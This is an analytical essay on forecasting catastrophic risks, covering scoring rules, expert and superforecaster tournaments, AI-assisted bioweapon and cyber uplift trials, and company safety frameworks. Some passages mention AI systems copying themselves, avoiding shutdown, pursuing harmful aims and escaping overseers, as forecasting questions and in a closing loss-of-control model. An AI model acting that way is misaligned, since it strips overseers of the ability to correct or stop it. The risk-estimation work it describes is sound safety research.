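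Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting their real credence. If someone has a credence of q but reports p, their expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. Some simpler rules reward dishonesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, someone who believed the probability was 3% would have the lowest expected penalty by reporting zero.

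The Brier score hardly separates small probabilities because the average penalty rises with the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability. Saying 3% when the true probability is 0.1% adds only about 0.0008 to a forecaster's average penalty, while saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, about twelve times as much.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities, and it has a direct connection with Bayes' rule, because the difference between two people's penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.1%, another gives each 3%, and none of the events happens. The record favours the lower forecasts by

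(0.999 ÷ 0.97)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19 to 1

If just one of the 100 events happens, that result is about 1.6 times as likely under the 3% forecasts as under the 0.1% forecasts. The 0.1% forecaster still gets a slightly better Brier score, so even with 100 results the choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster ranks higher.

A forecast of human extinction can be tested against only one result. If humanity survives, that favours a forecast of 0.1% over one of 3% by 1.03 to 1, which would hardly change anyone's mind. Asking about each year separately wouldn't help, because the yearly forecasts would have to add up to the same small total.

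### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and tried to persuade one another.

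The Forecasting Research Institute could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it explains that it tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The accuracy of those predictions is easy to measure, but someone can be good at guessing other people's opinions without knowing much about AI.

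The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about extinction from AI, which the median expert put at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and least about nuclear war. Some participants, most of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero, which *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* takes to mean "astronomically low". The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, but nobody could apply that penalty after human extinction.

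Few participants changed their minds. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that both general attitudes to danger and specific knowledge affected the estimates. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every danger.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been especially interested in extinction. Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning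 in the meantime.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this fits a less flattering explanation, in which people look for evidence that supports their existing views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. But someone who expects the danger to come from AI that doesn't exist yet should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

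### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations were all close to zero.

The two groups were also about equally accurate. They did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules which assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events, which didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it wasn't clearly more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

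The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other questions, which concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

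| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| General knowledge test score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Reading test score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The experts were not better at forecasting technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

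A larger test will come in 2030, when a question resolves on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people who disagreed about AI. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

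Even the small change among the worried group may not have come from the discussion. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

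There is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers. A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how probable they think each answer is. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think some event has a 30% chance of happening. The expected gap between them after they learn whether it happens is still 19 percentage points, unless one outcome would make the sceptic the more worried of the two.

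The two can expect the gap between their risk estimates to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the worried person gives the event a 60% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap would then grow to 24.5 points if the event happened and fall to 4.5 if it didn't. At a probability of 35%, halfway between theirs, the average gap would be 11.5 points, about 40% smaller than the current 19.

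Such questions are hard to find because the two sides make similar short-term predictions. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the 2023 study, the economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were not strong sources of disagreement. The worried group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that would persuade one group might therefore not persuade the other.

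The groups' forecasts were closer for the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% probability to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Not all the sceptics thought the risk small enough to ignore. One called a 1% risk high, and the group's final median of 0.12% is twelve times Buffon's threshold.

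### Choosing questions with a conditional tree

To find out how informative a question is, researchers ask for three numbers: the probability of the event, the risk of catastrophe if it happens, and the risk if it doesn't. The institute gives an example of a worried person who starts at 25%. They think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and they would lower their estimate of the risk to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because

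(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%

The next step is to calculate how much knowing the answer should improve the person's score on the catastrophe question. With the logarithmic score, the improvement is about 5% of what they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

In the institute's example, a sceptic starts with a probability of 1%, and would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens is worth about 9% as much as the oracle by the logarithmic score, but only 1.4% by the Brier score, which gives little credit for distinguishing 3% from 0.4%. Researchers who used the Brier score could therefore overlook the questions that matter most to sceptics.

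A conditional tree puts such questions in order. The most informative question comes first, with one branch for yes and another for no. On each branch, experts make new estimates and choose the question that would then be most informative. For example, a question about whether AI can avoid shutdown may be worth asking only if AI can already copy itself. The 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected came from this kind of work.

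The method needs many forecasts, because ten yes-or-no questions in a row produce 1,024 branches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI forecasters could make them all, which no human panel would have time to do. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Its researchers believe AI is improving at conditional questions but still behind the best superforecasters.

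### Percentages or odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, they asked the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of common and rare events, such as getting tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

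The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the estimates given as percentages. With eight billion people alive, the percentage estimate for AI implies 160 million expected deaths, and the lower estimate implies about 267. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would take the risk from AI seriously under the first estimate and ignore it under the second, although the same group supplied both.

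The survey changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change had the larger effect. Percentages may push people towards numbers between 1 and 99, as one reader of the results argued, and examples such as lightning and presidents may push them towards tiny ones. Neither figure is a very reliable estimate of the risk.

We don't know how much the format affects experts. An employee of the institute thought it would affect them less than the public, because most experts had already formed views about the risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on experts would matter. A change of format that lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000 would bring it to about 1 in 33,000.

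### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Researchers now survey forecasters about AI more often, which gives them more results to check. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since mid-2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with later events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey that collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom worked on or had studied AI.

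| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
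| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem in 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The first five forecasts are medians from the 2025 survey. The sixth is what most of the institute's panel expected, according to Todd, and the last comes from the institute's superforecasters. Todd is a member of the panel and chose which questions to discuss, so this is not a complete score.

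Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would be about 6% a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. That summer, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening before the end of the year.

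One early success can't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040, but together with the other results it suggests that forecasters repeatedly expected AI to improve too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, made in mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. Months of argument in 2022 did not similarly narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction.

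Some figures from these panels are not probabilities of the events they seem to describe. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", but the published account treated the answer as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could expect 20% of panellists to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that progress would be slower.

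### What a good record is evidence of

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about one million resolved questions found the combined forecasts on four platforms generally well calibrated, but with systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

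Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a forecaster's record on short-term questions is no evidence about the accuracy of their probability of extinction from AI. Superforecasters become well calibrated by answering questions about the near future, with similar past cases to learn from and regular corrections. Questions about extinction have none of these features. The paper's claim is slightly too strong, because someone who has repeatedly given 5% to things that almost never happen probably carries that habit into other estimates. But in the tournament, there was no link between accuracy and beliefs about extinction, and in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

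A good record on AI progress does help us decide whose forecasts of AI's abilities to trust. The trouble is that this accounts for little of the disagreement about catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, we can divide each group's final estimate by these figures to see roughly how dangerous they think it would be:

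20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

So they would still disagree by a factor of about 170 even if they were certain that such AI was coming. Part of this disagreement is about when it would arrive and how far it would surpass humans, which better forecasts of AI progress might help settle. The rest is about whether AI would develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, and how well people would respond.

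Forecasters who are good at predicting technology may be much worse at that last question. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo 2026) examines a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what the world would look like in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training runs. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which didn't happen. Forecasters can often predict an AI's test scores by extending a past trend, but they have no such trend for how governments will react to a dangerous AI.

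## Testing estimates of misuse risk

Most of the forecasters who estimated the risk of catastrophe gave a single number for the whole event. An estimate of misuse risk is easier to check because an attacker has to get through several stages, and researchers can study some of them separately even if no such attack has ever succeeded.

### The factors in a misuse estimate

Suppose that ten people a year seriously attempt some kind of mass attack. Without AI, each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people on average. The probability of a successful attack is then about 0.1% a year, and the expected loss is

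10 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year

Now suppose that a new AI model would triple an attacker's chance of success, but that its safeguards stop three quarters of attackers from getting any useful help. On average, the model multiplies an attacker's chance by

(0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 3) = 1.5

The expected loss rises to 150 deaths a year, so the model adds 50. Without safeguards it would add 200.

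| Factor | Invented value | What people can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | Past plots give a rough guide, but they are few and some stay secret |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 10,000 | Trials can cover single stages, but not a whole attack |
| Uplift | 3 times | Trials can compare people who have AI with people who don't |
| Attackers whom the safeguards stop | 75% | Testers can try to get past them, but real attackers may try harder or use another model |
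| Deaths if an attack succeeds | 100,000 | Past disasters and computer models give a wide range |

Errors in the factors multiply. Suppose the figures for attempts, success without AI and deaths could each be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If all three are too low by that much, the true loss is 125 times the estimate, or 18,750 deaths a year. If all three are too high by that much, it is about one death a year. Independent errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent and a factor of five marks the 90% range for each figure, the 90% range for the result is a factor of about 16 either way, or about 9 to 2,400 deaths a year.

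Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not narrow that range much. It could help show, for example, that the model raises the risk by half, but not whether the risk was large to begin with.

### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes an estimate of this kind for one narrow danger, that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The calculation has six factors: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could do the laboratory work, how often something else would stop them, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

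| | Yearly probability of an epidemic (90% range) | Deaths a year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| If AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The second row assumes that nobody adds further safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar figures. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

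The main figures are medians, so someone who maximises expected value should not use them unadjusted. The ranges extend much further above the medians than below them. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median, which would make the baseline about 8,000 deaths a year.

Intent is probably the hardest factor to measure. Righetti's baseline figures for the share of people who would try in a given year range from about one in 100 million to one in 3 million, depending on their training. No survey could check rates that low. The laboratory factor is much easier to test, because Righetti defined the AI threshold partly by a result that a trial could measure. In such a trial, AI would have to enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

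### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly divide people into a group with AI and a group without it, give both the same task, and compare the results.

Uplift can be large when the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.9. The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

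*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

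From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

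People with models did slightly better by other measures. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

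### What the null result rules out

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group finished that the trial had less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The researchers later calculated that this chance was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. The numbers of people who finished are only about 2.4 times as likely if models had no effect as if they doubled the odds, and about 6 times as likely as if they tripled them.

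But the trial was a severe test of what most forecasters expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

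The result is also good evidence that mid-2025 models had not crossed Righetti's threshold. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to 7 in favour of the models, so it excludes an increase of 10 points with the models. The evidence is indirect because the participants were mostly students, not graduates, and the researchers supplied the equipment and simplified some of the work.

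Although a trial of this size can detect a large increase in a fairly common success, it is too small to detect a large proportional increase in a rare one. In the invented example without safeguards, AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, tripling the expected deaths. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change directly.

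### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. METR (2026), in a post by one of the people who ran the trial, notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise, whereas a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model.

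In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that mistakes made before the practical work helped cause the null result. Some people had taken that result as proof that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no text can teach. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make a choice on a computer before they started the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part was up to 41%.

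So part of the barrier was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and that the older models did worse on badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. These are reasons to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but only a repeat could show how much, because better advice doesn't improve anyone's manual skill.

More recent trials have tested planning instead. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Amazon ran on an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One group planned with the model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the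 model. The researchers defined "material uplift" in advance as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

By this standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology. It did give material uplift in the radiological part, so Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Setting the standard beforehand stopped the company from explaining away a bad result. But the standard could miss an important change. One of the scales measured the estimated probability that a plan would succeed, and only a rise of at least 10 percentage points counted as material uplift. A rise from 1% to 6% would make success six times as likely but would not count.

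Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise in which novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Comparing a new model with a rival's makes sense if attackers can already use the rival's, but small increases compound. If each of ten successive models gives 20% more uplift than the one before, every developer can report a modest change, yet the tenth gives about six times as much uplift as the model before the first.

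### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Uplift trials leave out most of the other factors, so researchers have asked forecasters to judge the overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then said how their estimates would change if AI reached various milestones.

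The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but in April 2025 the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

If someone puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% once AI reaches the milestone, they can consistently give the milestone at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%, even with no risk otherwise. When they learned that AI had reached it, they should have raised their estimate fivefold, to 1.5%. Group medians need not be consistent in this way, but the gap is large enough to justify asking whether people really did raise their estimates to 1.5%.

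Forecasters may not have raised their estimates after o3 passed the milestone. Parry and colleagues began their survey after that, and their 77 respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028. The two surveys had different participants, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the comparison is only suggestive. One explanation is that people who imagine AI beating virologists on a test also imagine that it has become useful in a laboratory. When AI reaches that score years early and little else has changed, they may conclude that the test was easier than they had thought.

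The laboratory trial had a small effect on these estimates. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning its results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the respondents would estimate if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of the others did. The median answer was 0.7%. The respondents expected lower success rates with models, of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the trial would test those predictions long before anyone could learn much from the absence of an epidemic.

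In the 2025 study, the experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards, and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. People can test the safeguards on AI models and check whether firms refuse suspicious orders, but they can't test the 0.3% baseline in the same way. The baseline also isn't purely an estimate of misuse, because Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused.

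### Comparing a cyber model with the record

Cyberattacks are common enough that people can check estimates of cyber misuse against what happens. Suppose a model assumes that criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year on a country's hospitals and that 2% succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks. If AI doubles the success rate, there should be about 40. When the expected number is 20, the chance of 40 or more in a year is less than one in 10,000, provided that the attacks are independent. One year of good records could therefore be enough to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 4% one, whereas testing an estimate of how often lone attackers start epidemics might take centuries.

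However, the record tests only the product of the factors, not each factor. Forty successful attacks could also mean that AI has attracted twice as many attackers without making them more skilled. A model could give the right total by overestimating attempts and underestimating uplift. Hospitals might also have become better at noticing and reporting attacks.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* notes that the first real cases of AI misuse have already appeared. These cases prove that attackers use AI, but we usually can't tell whether an individual attack would have failed without it. A randomised trial can separate how much AI helps attackers from the effects of other factors. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run one because little was known about how the risk varies between kinds of attackers, particularly those with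 less than expert skill. In the trial, 157 people took on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

Records are also least useful for the worst attacks. A long list of ransomware cases helps people estimate next year's ransomware losses, but it may be of little use in estimating the risk of an attack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month. Anyone who extends the trend from small attacks to that one assumes that both involve the same kinds of attackers, weaknesses and defences.

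### Which catastrophes developers consider

Before a company can estimate or test a risk, someone has to decide that the risk is worth considering. Most leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. In its framework, Meta asks for a plausible causal pathway, which is a believable account of how a model could lead to the catastrophe.

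This requirement resembles small-probability discounting, since both leave some possible disasters out of a decision. But it has no numerical threshold, and it excludes dangers that nobody can explain. A catastrophe with a clear mechanism and a probability of one in a million could still meet the requirement. The closest parallel is the dropped pencil, which Ord and colleagues said we need not fear because there is no plausible way for it to destroy the world.

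The requirement can still lead people to neglect small probabilities, for two reasons. "Plausible" usually means "not too improbable", so anyone who applies the word is using an unstated threshold. The result can also depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities, as it did for the two colours of asbestos. Suppose there are 1,000 separate ways for a model to cause a disaster, each with a probability of one in 100,000. A reviewer who considers them one by one might reject them all as far-fetched, although their combined risk is about 1%.

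The best defence of the requirement is that a company can't design a test for a danger nobody can describe, and a list of everything conceivable would never end. That is a good reason to test the dangers with known pathways first, but it doesn't justify giving the others a probability of zero when adding up the total risk.

A company could reduce the problem by searching for new pathways, but few promise to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on set categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All 12 scored below 25% on stating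 how much risk they would accept, so an outsider can't easily tell what threshold they are using. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Dark speculation

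*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, called dark speculation, for identifying harms that nobody has listed yet. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events counts only the first group. Dark speculation is meant to help people imagine catastrophes in the third group so that someone can estimate their probability.

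The method pairs scenario writers with insurance underwriters, whose job is to put a price on risks. The writers describe a catastrophe in detail, including what causes it and what might have prevented it. The underwriters then estimate its probability and how much damage it would do. The two groups repeat the process as each learns from the other, and decision-makers then combine the results.

Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, the government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined attack in Atlanta at a specified date, time and place. Nothing like it had happened, but the scenario was specific enough for each insurer to look up which buildings and workers it covered in the area.

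In the simplest model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, catastrophes happen at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a random loss. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose writers produce three scenarios and underwriters price them as follows.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
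| A | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | $50 billion | $10 million |
| C | 1 in 20,000 | $1 trillion | $50 million |

The total is $70 million a year, whereas an estimate based only on past events would be zero. Most of the total comes from the least probable scenario, which someone using Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 would ignore.

Carpenter and colleagues think the method can also correct estimates that are too high. The risk that AI will ruin the economy is hard to estimate when it is described vaguely, but a detailed account shows everything that would have to go wrong. But detail can instead raise readers' estimates, because a vivid story often seems more believable than a bare outline, even though each added detail makes it less probable. This is one reason to keep the underwriters independent of the writers, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend.

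Underwriters normally check their prices against claims, but there are no claims for an unprecedented AI disaster. The method therefore produces estimates without testing them. People can still test how complete the list is by recording each new AI incident and checking whether anyone had described it beforehand. If eight of the next ten serious incidents were on nobody's list, the estimated total would probably be much too low.

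Another check is to have two teams write scenarios separately and use the overlap to estimate how many scenarios both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 of these, so they have missed an estimated 30. The true number missed is probably higher, because the same scenarios come easily to both teams, and the ones that are hard to imagine will be missing from both lists.

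## Testing estimates of loss-of-control risk

Some parts of an estimate of loss-of-control risk are unusually easy to test, because the harmful actions would come from the AI system itself, and its developer can run that system many times and record what it does. An estimate of misuse risk, by contrast, depends on how many people want to cause a disaster, which nobody can measure well. However, tests of today's models may be weak evidence about much more capable ones.

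### Four links

For an AI system to cause a catastrophe in this way, the model must have harmful aims or habits, it must act on them, its overseers must fail to stop it in time, and nobody must be able to reverse the damage. Suppose the first link has a probability of 10%, the second and third each have a probability of 10% if the earlier ones hold, and the last has a probability of 1%. The probability of catastrophe is then

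0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

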